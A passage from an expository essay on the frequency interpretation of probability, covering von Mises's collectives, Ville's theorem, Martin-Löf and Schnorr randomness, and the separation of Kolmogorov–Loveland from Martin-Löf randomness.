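It can be hard to find conditions in which frequencies are stable. Some physicists study oil droplets that "walk" across a vibrating film of oil, and want to know the probability that a droplet passes through a given region. According to Vervoort, they spent weeks, months and possibly years looking for such conditions. Slight changes in the vibration or the size of the droplet can disturb the frequencies. In other fields, probabilities are less precise. The climate is changing, but so far slowly enough for forecasters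 to give approximate probabilities of rain.

The definition still depends on experiments that nobody performs, because Vervoort requires only that repetition be possible. He replies that physics is full of such conditionals. Textbooks define the electric field at a point by the force that a tiny charge would experience if it were there. But the surrounding charges determine that force. Vervoort has to say that the conditions of a coin toss likewise determine the frequency, even if they don't determine each result, and whether they do depends on what he means by "identical conditions".

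Vervoort's answer is that conditions are identical insofar as a stable distribution of results emerges from them. This makes it true by definition that frequencies stabilise under identical conditions, so if they fail to stabilise, the conditions must have been different. He compares this with measuring a magnetic field at 0.5 tesla many times and then at 0.7, which would lead physicists to look for a change in the surroundings or a fault in the instrument.

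This does not make the definition of probability itself circular, because an experimenter can write instructions for throwing a die without mentioning probability, follow them and see whether the frequencies settle. It is harder to decide whether they have settled. Suppose two people follow the same instructions for 100 tosses of a coin and get 43 and 56 heads. Either the conditions differed or one of them was luckier. Vervoort says the precision is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.1 here, so both results are compatible with 1/2. But he takes this figure from the central limit theorem, which is about trials that already have probabilities. To that extent, his "stabilisation" does assume what he set out to define. This need not bother physicists, who routinely use theory to judge the accuracy of instruments, but it matters if the aim is to explain probability in terms of frequencies alone.

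### When the frequencies never settle

Frequencies do not always settle in practice. Fröhlich and colleagues cite experimental evidence that some keep fluctuating over very long periods of observation, and they quote Kolmogorov's remark that there is no general reason to expect a random phenomenon to have a definite probability. They still use an infinite sequence of trials in their theory, but they don't require the relative frequencies to converge to a limit.

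Suppose a coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of each run, the count stands as follows:

| Tosses so far | Last run | Heads so far | Frequency of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | tails | 1 | 0.333 |
| 7 | heads | 5 | 0.714 |
| 15 | tails | 5 | 0.333 |
| 31 | heads | 21 | 0.677 |
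| 63 | tails | 21 | 0.333 |
| 127 | heads | 85 | 0.669 |

Each run is one toss longer than all the earlier runs put together, so it always changes the frequency of heads a lot. The frequency is exactly 1/3 after every run of tails and approaches 2/3 after the runs of heads. It has no limit, because no number is within, say, 0.1 of both 1/3 and 2/3.

This would not show at a coarse enough precision. From the eighth toss onwards, the frequency stays between 0.3 and 0.7, so on Vervoort's definition it has settled to within 0.2 of 1/2. But someone who stopped after 63 tosses would report a probability of 0.33, and someone who stopped after 127 would report 0.67.

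Fröhlich and colleagues use the *cluster points* of the frequencies instead. A number is a cluster point if the frequency keeps coming back to within any given distance of it, however late in the series we start looking. Unlike with a limit, the frequency doesn't have to stay close. In the doubling sequence, every number from 1/3 to 2/3 is a cluster point, because the frequency keeps moving back and forth between them in ever smaller steps. The lowest cluster point, 1/3, is the *lower probability* of heads, and the highest, 2/3, is the *upper probability*. If the frequency has a limit, the two are equal and we get an ordinary probability.

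Lower and upper probabilities don't add up in the usual way. Tails also has a lower probability of 1/3, so the two lower probabilities sum to 2/3, even though every toss must give heads or tails. This is because the frequencies of heads and tails are never near 1/3 at the same time.

Some subjectivists had already arrived at such intervals by starting from bets rather than frequencies. In Peter Walley's theory, a person may have one price for buying a bet and a higher one for selling it. With the interval above, they would pay up to about 33p for a bet that pays £1 on heads, but would not sell it for less than about 67p. Fröhlich and colleagues prove that, when the number of possible outcomes is finite, any coherent system of such prices matches the long-run averages of some sequence. In those cases, a subjectivist's interval can always have a frequency interpretation, though the proof does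 not connect it to any process in the world.

Their treatment of conditional probability is less convincing in one respect. They count how often A occurs among the trials in which B occurs, even if B occurs only once. If A also occurs in that trial, its probability given B is 1. They see this as an advantage over Kolmogorov's ratio, which is undefined when B has probability 0. But the probability of 1 comes from a single trial, as it did when finite frequentism was applied to the coin that someone tossed once and melted down.

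Estimating the interval from data is harder than defining it. The survey *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes a method that Walley and Terrence Fine proposed in 1982, which ignores an initial part of the series and takes the lowest frequency reached after it as the estimate of the lower probability. After 127 tosses of the doubling sequence, ignoring the first 10 gives the correct value, 1/3, but ignoring the first 99 gives 0.58, because the frequency has only risen since then. Walley and Fine showed that their method succeeds, but in a model where each trial already has a lower probability.

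Without such an assumption, we cannot determine the interval from a finite number of tosses, just as we could not determine the limit. If the doubling sequence started to alternate after 127 tosses, both ends of the interval would be 1/2. Fröhlich and colleagues acknowledge that no finite part of a sequence affects its limiting behaviour, and they think their theory will need assumptions about randomness before anyone can apply it to finite data.

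## What makes a sequence of outcomes random?

A coin that alternates forever between heads and tails has the same limiting frequency of heads as a fair coin, 1/2. But nobody would call its results random, and anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every toss. To distinguish the two coins, frequentists have to say what a random sequence must have besides a limiting frequency.

Von Mises proposed an answer in 1919. He thought that probability theory should be about random sequences, just as geometry is about lines and planes, so its axioms should describe them. He called such sequences *collectives*. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, state his two conditions for a coin:

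- The relative frequency of heads has a limit, p.
- If a selection rule picks infinitely many tosses, the relative frequency of heads among those tosses has the same limit, p.

A *selection rule* picks tosses using only their positions in the sequence and the outcomes of earlier tosses. "Pick the tosses at prime-numbered positions" and "pick every toss that follows nine heads in a row" are selection rules. "Pick the heads" is not, because it uses the outcome of the toss being picked.

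If the alternating coin starts with heads, the rule "pick tosses 1, 3, 5 and so on" picks only heads. The frequency of heads among the picked tosses is 1 instead of 1/2, so the sequence is not a collective. Someone who bet on heads at only those tosses would win every time, which is why von Mises called his second condition the principle of the excluded gambling system. He based it on experience, since gamblers had tried many systems and none had worked. *Roots of Randomness*, a chapter on his theory, reports that he compared it to the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion machines.

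### Multiplying probabilities

The second condition is also why frequentists can multiply probabilities. Suppose we group a coin's tosses into pairs and ask how often both tosses are heads. If the sequence is a collective with p = 1/2, the first toss is heads in half the pairs, because "pick the odd-numbered tosses" is a selection rule. Among those pairs, the second toss is heads half the time, because "pick the even-numbered tosses that follow heads" is also a selection rule. So both are heads in 1/4 of the pairs. The alternating coin gives heads and then tails in every pair, so the frequency is 0.

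Vervoort argues that von Mises didn't need this condition, because Kolmogorov's axioms can be proved for limiting frequencies without it. This is true of the axioms for finite collections of events, but those axioms don't imply that successive tosses are independent. *Roots of Randomness* argues conversely that anyone who identifies probabilities with limiting frequencies, and multiplies them for successive tosses, has already assumed that the selections used above leave the frequency unchanged. A frequentist can drop the general condition, but must then assume parts of it whenever a calculation requires them.

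### Does any sequence meet the condition?

The first objection was that collectives don't exist. Suppose a coin lands heads on tosses 2, 3, 7, 8 and so on. A rule that lists those same tosses is stated only in terms of positions, but it picks exactly the heads. Every sequence with infinitely many heads has such a rule. If all lists of positions are allowed, the only possible values of p are 0 and 1. The mathematician Erich Kamke made this objection, and Maurice Fréchet repeated it at a conference in Geneva in 1937.

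Von Mises replied that nobody could make a list of the heads without using the outcomes. *Roots of Randomness* attributes the disagreement to different views of mathematics. Kamke thought of every list of numbers as already existing, while von Mises thought of a collective as growing toss by toss, so that no list of its heads is available beforehand. His reply makes sense for gamblers, but it leaves the definition vague, because whether a list is allowed now depends on how someone arrived at it as well as on which numbers it contains.

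Arthur Copeland, Reichenbach and Karl Popper each suggested a much smaller set of rules, those that pick every toss coming straight after a given pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. Sequences that pass the tests based on these rules are easy to construct. If we write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, we can list every finite string in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on) and join them to get 0100011011000…. In the long run, heads and tails follow any pattern equally often. But anyone who knows how the sequence was built can predict every toss, so von Mises rejected this solution.

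Abraham Wald heard Popper present the idea at a seminar in Vienna in February 1935 and immediately responded with his own proposal. He allowed any family of selection rules that is *countable*, meaning that we can list the rules, even if the list never ends. People have to state a rule in some language, and a language with a countable stock of symbols has only countably many finite sentences. There are uncountably many lists of positions, so most of them have no description. Wald proved that for any countable family of rules, and any p between 0 and 1, there are as many collectives as there are real numbers.

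The proof for p = 1/2 is short if we treat sequences as numbers. With 1 for heads and 0 for tails, each sequence is the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1. The sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails fill an interval of length 1/8. The argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* gives in more technical terms, has three steps:

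1. Émile Borel showed in 1909 that the sequences whose frequency of heads does not tend to 1/2 have total length zero. This means that we can cover them with intervals whose lengths add up to as little as we like.
2. Joseph Doob showed in 1936 that the same is true of the sequences that fail any one selection rule. The rule decides before each toss, so the tosses it picks behave like the tosses of a fair coin.
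3. We cover the sequences that fail the first rule with intervals of total length 1/4, those that fail the second with 1/8, the third with 1/16 and so on. These lengths add up to 1/2, so at least half of the numbers between 0 and 1 are sequences that pass every rule.

The third step works only if the rules can be listed. It also adds up infinitely many lengths, which resembles the countable additivity that limiting frequencies can violate. But von Mises could accept this step, because the lengths don't have to be probabilities and are used only to prove that the sequences exist.

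Wald's theorem left open which countable family of rules to use, and in 1940 the logician Alonzo Church chose the rules that an algorithm can carry out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, he argued that a roulette system is useless to a player who can't calculate when to bet. Every algorithm has a finite description, so there are only countably many, and Wald's theorem applies. No algorithm can generate a collective in Church's sense (unless p is 0 or 1), because a gambler could use that algorithm to calculate each toss in advance and pick only the heads.

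Church's family of computable rules is still too small for some ordinary calculations. Suppose someone glues two coins together so that they always show the same face. Each coin's results may pass every computable rule, but "pick the first coin's tosses when the second coin lands heads" picks only heads. This rule is not computable, because no algorithm can generate the second coin's results. Yet to calculate that two separate coins both land heads 1/4 of the time, we have to assume that this rule doesn't change how often the first coin lands heads. *Roots of Randomness* concludes that physical independence between the coin and whatever makes the selection is more fundamental than computability.

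### Ville's theorem

Jean Ville, a French student who attended the same seminar in Vienna, found a gap that no choice of countable family can close. He announced it in 1936 and published the proof in 1939. Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein (2006), in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, state the theorem in this form. For any countable family of selection rules, there is an infinite sequence of heads and tails such that:

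- the relative frequency of heads tends to 1/2;
- for every rule in the family that picks infinitely many tosses, the relative frequency of heads among those tosses also tends to 1/2;
- however many tosses we count from the start, the relative frequency of heads is never above 1/2.

So the sequence is a collective relative to the whole family, but heads never outnumber tails. With a fair coin, the probability that heads never outnumber tails is about 8% in 100 tosses, 0.8% in 10,000 and 0.08% in a million, and it is zero over an endless series.

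The *law of the iterated logarithm* makes a stronger prediction. With probability 1, the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin keeps departing from n/2 by nearly

√(n × ln ln n / 2),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million tosses, this is about 1,146 heads. The departures occur infinitely often in both directions, so heads must take the lead again and again. In Ville's sequence they never do.

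### How the proof works

Lieb and colleagues begin with a finite family of rules. They build the sequence one toss at a time, and before each toss they check which rules would pick it, given the results so far. If that exact combination of rules has come up an even number of times before, they write tails, and if it has come up an odd number of times, they write heads. Suppose rule A picks every toss and rule B picks every toss that follows heads:

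| Toss | Rules that pick it | Earlier tosses with the same combination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | tails |
| 2 | A | 1 | heads |
| 3 | A and B | 0 | tails |
| 4 | A | 2 | tails |
| 5 | A | 3 | heads |
| 6 | A and B | 1 | heads |
| 7 | A and B | 2 | tails |
| 8 | A | 4 | tails |

The tosses that only A picks alternate between tails and heads, starting with tails, and so do those that both rules pick. Every head therefore has an earlier tail to match it, so heads never lead. Each combination of rules contributes at most one unmatched tail. Ten rules have 1,024 combinations, so tails can never lead by more than 1,024, either overall or among the tosses that any one rule picks. This is a negligible fraction of a long enough series, so all the frequencies tend to 1/2.

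Wald had used the same construction, with heads and tails swapped, to show that collectives exist. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that his example already had the defect that Ville's theorem describes.

With infinitely many rules, the construction can fail, because each toss might have a new combination, which would make every toss tails. Adding the rules one by one at fixed points in the sequence isn't enough, because a rule might pick only one toss after each addition, always in a new combination, and so pick only tails.

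Lieb and colleagues solve this by assigning each toss to a level. At level k, they consider only the first k rules, which have at most 2ᵏ combinations. A rule has to pick at least 3ᵏ tosses at that level before any toss it picks can move up to the next level. At level 10, there are at most 1,024 unmatched tails among at least 59,049 tosses, or less than 2%. This fraction shrinks at each level, so the frequency of heads among the tosses the rule picks tends to 1/2.

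The sequence can also be far more regular than chance would allow. In n tosses of a fair coin, the typical departure from an even split grows with √n, so it is about 32 times as large in a million tosses as in a thousand. In the constructed sequence, the bound on the lead of tails can instead grow as any positive power of n below 1/2. With n^0.1, for example, the bound only doubles between a thousand tosses and a million.

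### Betting against Ville's sequence

Suppose a gambler starts with £1, bets £1 on tails at even odds on every toss, and stops if the money runs out. The gambler's capital is £1 plus £1 for each toss by which tails outnumber heads. With a fair coin, about 92% of such gamblers go broke within 100 tosses. In Ville's sequence, heads never outnumber tails, so the gambler never goes broke.

The capital also grows without limit if the family contains, for each whole number k, the rule "pick a toss whenever tails lead by exactly k". Suppose instead that the lead had an upper limit, and let k be the highest value it reached infinitely often. Tails at a lead of k would raise the lead to k + 1, so from some point on the rule for k would pick only heads. This is impossible because Ville's sequence passes that rule. All these rules are computable, so Church's family includes them.

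Selection rules miss this opportunity because they detect only a bias in the frequency, which would give the gambler a steady average profit per bet. If tails lead by 10 after 1,000 tosses and by 20 after a million, the frequency of heads has risen from 0.495 to 0.49999. The gambler's average profit per toss has almost vanished, even though the capital has grown from £11 to £21.

Ville considered all *betting strategies* in which a gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes some fraction of their current capital, from none to all, on each toss at even odds. The fraction and the choice of heads or tails can depend on earlier results. He called the record of the gambler's capital a *martingale*. Its defining property is that the present capital is the average of the two amounts it could become after the next toss. For example, someone with £5 who stakes £1 will have £6 or £4.

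Betting strategies can exploit every bias that selection rules detect. If a rule picks tosses of which 60% are heads, a gambler can stake a tenth of the capital on heads at each of them. Six wins and four losses then multiply the capital by 1.1⁶ × 0.9⁴, or about 1.16. Betting strategies are not limited to these biases, because Ville proved that for any property with probability zero, such as heads never taking the lead, a single strategy can make its capital grow without limit on every sequence with that property.

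He argued that if gambling systems are impossible, systems that vary the stakes should be impossible too. But this requirement can't cover every strategy, because for any given sequence some strategy wins, just as some list of positions picks out its heads. Later definitions, such as Martin-Löf randomness, use computability to limit which tests a random sequence must pass.

Few people understood Ville's proposal at the time. He was not allowed to publish his proofs until his thesis was accepted, so Fréchet presented the work for him in Geneva. Von Mises admitted he did not understand the part about betting. He accepted the theorem about selection rules but wrote that he did not see it as an objection.

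### Randomness for a purpose

Wald complained in Geneva that critics who had attacked the theory for excluding some sequences were now attacking it for not excluding enough. He also suggested excluding Ville's sequences by using rules that would almost certainly stop picking tosses if the coin were fair. One such rule is "pick a toss whenever the lead of tails reaches a new high, but stop for good once heads lead". A random sequence would have to make all such rules stop. Fréchet thought this spoiled the simplicity of the theory, and nobody seems to have developed Wald's suggestion further.

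Wald and von Mises relied mainly on a more practical answer, which is that a sequence has to pass only the few selection rules that matter in a particular problem. Von Mises came to treat the second condition as an agreement to assume, in each problem, that the selections we make there don't change the frequencies. If the resulting predictions are wrong, we learn that the assumption was false.

This answer is strengthened by the fact that Ville's sequence can pass many ordinary tests. Suppose we cut it into blocks of 100 tosses and start a new count in each block. If the family contains enough rules about positions and patterns, every possible block will occur as often as it would with a fair coin, and heads will never take the lead in only about 8% of the blocks. The peculiarity shows up only in the running total from the first toss. *Roots of Randomness* notes that von Mises could derive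 a version of the law of the iterated logarithm for finite series like these, which are the only ones anyone observes.

The same chapter grants that von Mises was wrong to equate gambling systems with selection rules, but regards the mistake as unimportant. It probably is unimportant for calculations with blocks. But von Mises justified his second condition by arguing that gambling systems fail, and a gambler can become as rich as they like by betting on tails in Ville's sequence. The chapter also raises a problem for the practical answer. A coin's results don't depend on which calculation someone later decides to make, so if they could have made a different one, the results should pass the rules for that one too.

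Some recent work nevertheless leaves the family of rules open. *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* (2022) defines randomness relative to any countable set of rules, with Church's definition as a special case. *Kolmogorov and von Mises viewpoints to the Greenburger-Horne-Zeilinger paradox*, a paper on quantum physics, endorses von Mises's view that the physical phenomenon, not a mathematical theory, should determine the rules.

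*Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning* (Derr and Williamson, 2025) applies the idea to computer programs that make predictions about people. Suppose a program predicts that 300 of 1,000 loan applicants will default, and 400 of the applicants are women. By one common criterion, the predictions are fair to women if the program predicts default for 120 of them, the same 30% as among all applicants. Picking out the women works like a selection rule, and the predictions are fair if it leaves the frequency unchanged. A second criterion applies the same test separately to people who did and did not default. Derr and Williamson use infinite sequences, and their rules cannot depend on earlier outcomes, but otherwise they follow von Mises. They conclude that predictions are fair to a set of groups exactly when they are random relative to those groups.

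So no useful predictions are fair to every possible group. The 300 applicants with a prediction of default are themselves a group, and the frequency among them is 100%. This is Kamke's objection again, so someone has to choose the groups, and Derr and Williamson call this an ethical choice. They see no ethical significance in the groups that an algorithm could pick out, so they reject any universal definition of randomness based on computability. They describe Martin-Löf randomness as if it only required a sequence to pass computable selection rules. Ville's theorem shows that this requirement is too weak, but their argument doesn't depend on that description.

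Their case is convincing for fairness, since nobody expects to work out mathematically which groups deserve protection, but less so for games of chance. A casino cannot know which systems its customers will try, so it needs a roulette wheel on which no system works. This is a reason to want a definition like Church's, or a stricter one.

### Is a relative probability still objective?

Von Mises called a limiting frequency a probability only if the sequence was a collective. If the rules we choose determine whether a sequence is a collective, they also determine whether the probability exists. If someone bets on every third toss of the alternating coin, the tosses they pick also alternate, so heads has a frequency of 1/2 among them. Relative to that rule, the sequence is a collective and the probability of heads is 1/2. Relative to the rule of betting on every second toss, the same sequence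 is not a collective, so heads has no probability.

Real data have the same problem. The death rate of 0.011 among von Mises's insured men may be a probability relative to selection rules that ignore smoking, but if smokers die more often, it is not a probability relative to the rule "pick the smokers". Choosing a reference class therefore means choosing selection rules.

A frequentist can reply that randomness can be relative to a choice of rules without being subjective. Once we have chosen the rules, whether they change the frequency is a fact about the sequence, whatever anyone believes. This is a good reply, but it doesn't explain how we should choose the rules. If we choose the rules that a particular bettor knows how to use, the probability depends on what that person knows, which brings the account much closer to subjectivism than von Mises wanted.

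We might choose more objectively by allowing every rule whose selections have no physical connection with the coin, whatever anyone knows or intends. "Pick every second toss" would qualify, so the alternating coin would not be random for anyone. But von Mises wanted to use collectives to explain independence, and this definition already assumes a form of independence. Also, a second coin with no connection to the first could happen to land heads exactly when the first does. Picking the tosses where the second coin lands heads would then select all of the first coin's heads and none of its tails, so the first coin would not count as random. If we dismissed that coincidence as too improbable, we would again be using probability to define probability.

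## Do modern definitions of randomness rescue the frequency account?

No sequence has every property that has probability 1 for a fair coin. Each infinite sequence has probability 0, so differing from that sequence is a property with probability 1, and the sequence itself lacks it. This rules out one obvious remedy after Ville's theorem, which was to require a random sequence to have every such property.

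Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish mathematician who studied with Kolmogorov in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, solved the problem by considering only properties that an algorithm can test for. As in Wald's proof, there are only countably many such properties, so nearly all sequences have all of them. According to Bienvenu and colleagues, Martin-Löf was not familiar with the work of Wald, Church or Ville when he arrived at this definition, which he published in 1966.

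### A test for too many heads

A *Martin-Löf test* consists of an endless series of levels, each of which is a set of sequences. For a fair coin, the levels have to meet three conditions:

- A single algorithm, given k, lists finite strings of heads and tails, perhaps without end. Level k contains every infinite sequence that begins with one of the listed strings.
- Each level contains the next one.
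- The probability of level k is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every level. It is *Martin-Löf random* if it fails no such test.

For example, to test for too many heads, let level k contain every sequence in which, at some point from toss 200 + 35k onwards, more than 60% of the tosses so far are heads. An algorithm can list all the strings of at least that length with more than 60% heads. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of more than 60% heads in n tosses is at most e^(−0.02n). These bounds add up to less than 2⁻ᵏ over all n from 200 + 35k onwards. So level 1 starts at toss 235 and has a probability of at most 1/2, and level 10 starts at toss 550 with a probability of at most 1/1,024.

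A sequence with a limiting frequency of 0.7 belongs to every level and fails. One with a limiting frequency of 0.55 passes, but it fails a similar test with a threshold of 52%. If we use thresholds as close to 1/2 as we like, and do the same for tails, only sequences in which the frequency of heads tends to 1/2 pass every test. In *Random Sequences*, van Lambalgen (1987) uses a similar test to prove that Martin-Löf random sequences have the right limiting frequencies, and adds that the law of the iterated logarithm can be treated in the same way. Ville's sequence also fails a test. With a fair coin, heads almost always take the lead sooner or later, so each level can consist of the sequences in which heads have not yet led after a large enough number of tosses.

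Any sequence that an algorithm can generate also fails, because level k can contain just the sequences that share its first k terms. But van Lambalgen points out that a machine can produce a Martin-Löf random sequence if it is allowed to revise each term a finite number of times. The definition applies to the finished sequence, however it was produced.

Martin-Löf also proved that a single test can replace all the others. An algorithm can list the tests. Level 1 of the combined test consists of level 2 of the first test on the list, level 3 of the second, level 4 of the third and so on, so its probability is at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. Each later level of the combined test starts one level further along in every test on the list. A sequence that fails any of the tests also fails the combined one.

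### Short programs and rich gamblers

Two other definitions pick out exactly the same sequences. One uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string. A very short program can print a million heads in a row, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs with fewer than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of n tosses can be compressed by more than 10 bits.

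A surplus of heads makes a string compressible. About 2^971,000 strings of a million tosses have exactly 600,000 heads, so a program can identify one of them by its place in a list, which takes about 971,000 bits instead of a million.

Martin-Löf's first idea was to call a sequence random if none of its initial segments could be compressed by more than some fixed number of bits. He discovered that no sequence has this property. Suppose a sequence of coin tosses begins 101. Putting an extra 1 in front gives 1101, which is 13 in binary. A program for the first 16 tosses then needs to contain only the last 13. It counts them, writes 13 in binary, drops the first 1 to recover 101, and prints 101 followed by the 13 tosses. This saves 3 bits, not counting a fixed set of instructions. Encoding the first 20 tosses in the same way saves 20 bits, and the saving grows without limit as more of the opening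 tosses are encoded.

The trick works because the length of the program carries information for free. Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin independently closed this loophole by requiring programs to be self-delimiting, so that the machine can tell where a program ends without a separate marker. If K stands for complexity in this sense, one version of the *Levin–Schnorr theorem* is:

A sequence is Martin-Löf random if and only if there is a constant c such that K(first n terms) ≥ n − c for every n.

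The remaining definition uses betting strategies. Given a Martin-Löf test, a gambler can buy a separate bet on each level that pays £1 if the sequence belongs to that level. At fair odds, the bet on level k costs at most £2⁻ᵏ, so the bets cost at most £1 in total. If the sequence fails the test, every bet pays and the gambler's capital grows without limit. Conversely, a gambler who starts with £1 and bets at fair odds has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ of ever having more than £2ᵏ. The sequences on which this happens can therefore serve as level k of a test.

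### Schnorr's objection

The first half of this argument assumes that the gambler can price the bet on level k after each toss, which requires knowing the probability that the sequence will belong to that level. But the algorithm may list strings forever, and each new string can raise the probability, so the gambler can calculate better and better lower bounds without ever knowing how close they are.

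Claus-Peter Schnorr, who introduced betting strategies into the theory around 1970, thought this counted against Martin-Löf's definition. He saw no reason to allow approximations from below but not from above, and concluded that the definition excludes too many sequences. One of his two alternatives requires only that no *computable* strategy makes a gambler's capital grow without limit. A strategy is computable if an algorithm can calculate the gambler's capital to any accuracy. The other alternative uses only tests in which an algorithm can calculate the probability of each level. Both count as random some sequences that are not Martin-Löf random.

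The test for too many heads meets Schnorr's stricter standard. The first 1,000 tosses are enough to find the probability of level 1 to within about one in ten million, because the bounds for all later tosses add up to no more than that. Van Lambalgen found it hard to think of natural tests that fail the standard, so hardly any familiar statistical law depends on the tests Schnorr rejected. Once those tests are rejected, however, no single test can replace all the others.

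### Reading the sequence in any order

One might answer Schnorr by keeping computable strategies and giving the gambler more freedom. The gambler now faces an endless row of covered coins and may uncover them in any order, choose the next coin based on those already seen, and look at a coin without betting on it. A sequence is *Kolmogorov–Loveland random* if no computable strategy for betting on it in this way makes the gambler's winnings grow without limit. This is the strongest successor to von Mises's principle of the excluded gambling system, since the gambler still has to bet before seeing the outcome but has every other freedom that an algorithm can use.

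Being able to look ahead partly makes up for not knowing the exact odds. Suppose that the odd-numbered coins and the even-numbered coins both form sequences that fail Martin-Löf's combined test. A gambler uncovers odd-numbered coins, without betting, until the algorithm lists a string that puts them in level k. The gambler then bets that the even-numbered coins begin with one of the strings listed for level k so far, which are finite in number, so the gambler can calculate fair odds. A second gambler does the same with odd and even swapped. At every level, one half takes at least as long as the other to appear on the list. The gambler who uncovers that half first wins, because the other half's string has been listed by the time the bet is made. Since there are infinitely many levels, at least one of the two gamblers must win infinitely often.

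Merkle, Miller and colleagues (2005) use an argument of this kind in *Kolmogorov-Loveland Randomness and Stochasticity*. They prove that whenever an algorithm splits the positions of a Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequence into two infinite sets, the terms in at least one set form a Martin-Löf random sequence.

Every Martin-Löf random sequence is also Kolmogorov–Loveland random. Whether the reverse holds was an open question from at least 1998. Merkle and colleagues wrote that a positive answer would be "a striking argument against Schnorr's criticism", because gamblers with computable strategies could then detect everything that Martin-Löf's tests detect. They added that most researchers expected the answer to be no.

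*Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness* (Liu and Meng, November 2026) proved that the two notions differ, as most researchers had expected. Liu and Meng used OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra to help construct the sequences and develop the proof. They illustrate the idea with three bits tied together by a parity equation. Suppose that three of the covered coins must show an even number of heads, either zero or two. Any two of these coins are fair and independent, but together they determine the third. A gambler who knows which three coins are tied can uncover two of them and double the stake by betting on the last. A gambler who doesn't know may uncover all three before noticing the pattern, and by then it is too late to bet. A Martin-Löf test avoids this problem because it can check the equation after all three coins are visible.

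Each sequence in the proof contains infinitely many separate blocks of coins, and each block satisfies many such equations. Fair coins satisfy r independent equations with probability 2⁻ʳ. The test can try every set of equations with a short enough description, so it needs no advance information about which equations hold. At level k, it accepts a program of d bits if the program describes at least 2d + k + 1 equations. For example, a 20-bit program must describe at least 42 equations to be accepted at level 1. There are about a million 20-bit programs, so the probability that fair coins satisfy any of the sets accepted at this length is at most 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁴², or about one in 4 million. The bounds for all program lengths add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ.

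The gambler, by contrast, has to find the block in time. Liu and Meng place a block with r equations on r² coins in a pool of r⁸. If r is 1,000, a million coins are hidden among 10²⁴, and each coin belongs to at most two in every 10¹⁸ of the candidate blocks. A gambler who uncovers the whole pool will reach coins whose outcomes are already determined, but cannot stake much on all of them. Liu and Meng show that any winning strategy still wins if the gambler scales down the stakes so that the squares of the fractions of capital staked add up to at most 1/2. The fractions staked on a block's coins then add up to at most √2/r² on average over the candidate blocks, or about 1.4 millionths for r = 1,000.

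The first block is chosen to resist the first strategy on a list of all computable strategies, the second to resist the first two, and so on. A strategy may have the locations of some blocks built into it, but from some point on, every block is chosen to resist it. Almost every sequence built this way is Kolmogorov–Loveland random, but they all fail the same Martin-Löf test.

Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness is still close to Martin-Löf randomness. Suppose a gambler starts with coin 1 and, after uncovering coin n, goes to coin 2n if it shows tails and to coin 2n + 1 if it shows heads. Each coin can then be reached by only one series of earlier results. Petrović (2026) proved in *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?* that every computable rule that moves steadily forward and has this property picks a Martin-Löf random sequence out of any Kolmogorov–Loveland random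 one, including those that Liu and Meng constructed. The result does not cover the rule "uncover every second coin", because its positions don't depend on the earlier results.

The separation means that "no gambling system works" and "no statistical test fails" are different requirements, even when computable gamblers are allowed the most freedom in how they bet. Someone who follows von Mises in starting from gambling systems therefore has a good reason to side with Schnorr. The difference matters little for ordinary statistics, since sequences of both kinds have the right limiting frequencies and obey the law of the iterated logarithm.

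### Which comes first, the sequence or the probability?

Von Mises's slogan was that the collective comes first and the probability afterwards. Martin-Löf's definition, as van Lambalgen points out, reverses the order. We have to know the probabilities before we can say that level k has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ, or that a gambler's odds are fair. The version with programs has the same problem, though less visibly, because the bound n − c is right only for a fair coin. A coin with a 0.6 probability of heads produces strings that can be compressed by about 3%, so for that coin we have to compare a string's complexity with its probability rather than its length.

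Van Lambalgen gives an example in which the limiting frequencies don't determine the right probabilities. Suppose the probability of heads on toss n is ½ × (1 + 1/√(n + 1)), which is 0.75 on toss 3, 0.55 on toss 99 and 0.505 on toss 9,999. We can expect about 501,000 heads in a million tosses, and the limiting frequency is 1/2. With probability 1, no computable selection rule changes that limiting frequency, so the results form a collective in Church's sense. Yet if a gambler bets on heads at even odds, staking a fraction 1/√(n + 1) of the capital on toss n, the capital will grow without limit with probability 1. The results are therefore random relative to the shrinking bias but not relative to a fair coin, even though both give a limiting frequency of 1/2.

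A strict frequentist could object that "the probability of heads on toss 99" has no meaning in a single run. Van Lambalgen says that giving it a meaning would require an infinite series of infinite runs, in which we could count how often toss 99 lands heads. But a frequentist who makes this objection must also give up Martin-Löf's definition of randomness for single runs, because the definition depends on such probabilities.

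A more promising reply is to treat the numbers as mere weights, as von Mises could treat the lengths in Wald's proof. For each p between 0 and 1, we give a string with h heads and t tails the weight pʰ(1 − p)ᵗ. We then define the probability of heads as the value of p for which the sequence is Martin-Löf random under these weights. There is at most one such value, because it has to equal the limiting frequency.

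Tadaki (2016), in *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness*, proposes to identify the results of endless repeated trials with Martin-Löf random sequences. These have an advantage over collectives, because an outcome with weight 0 never occurs in a sequence that is Martin-Löf random relative to those weights. In a collective, a coin can land on its edge infinitely many times, as long as the limiting frequency of such tosses is 0. But Tadaki keeps the usual mathematical theory of probability as the foundation and offers the sequences as an addition to it.

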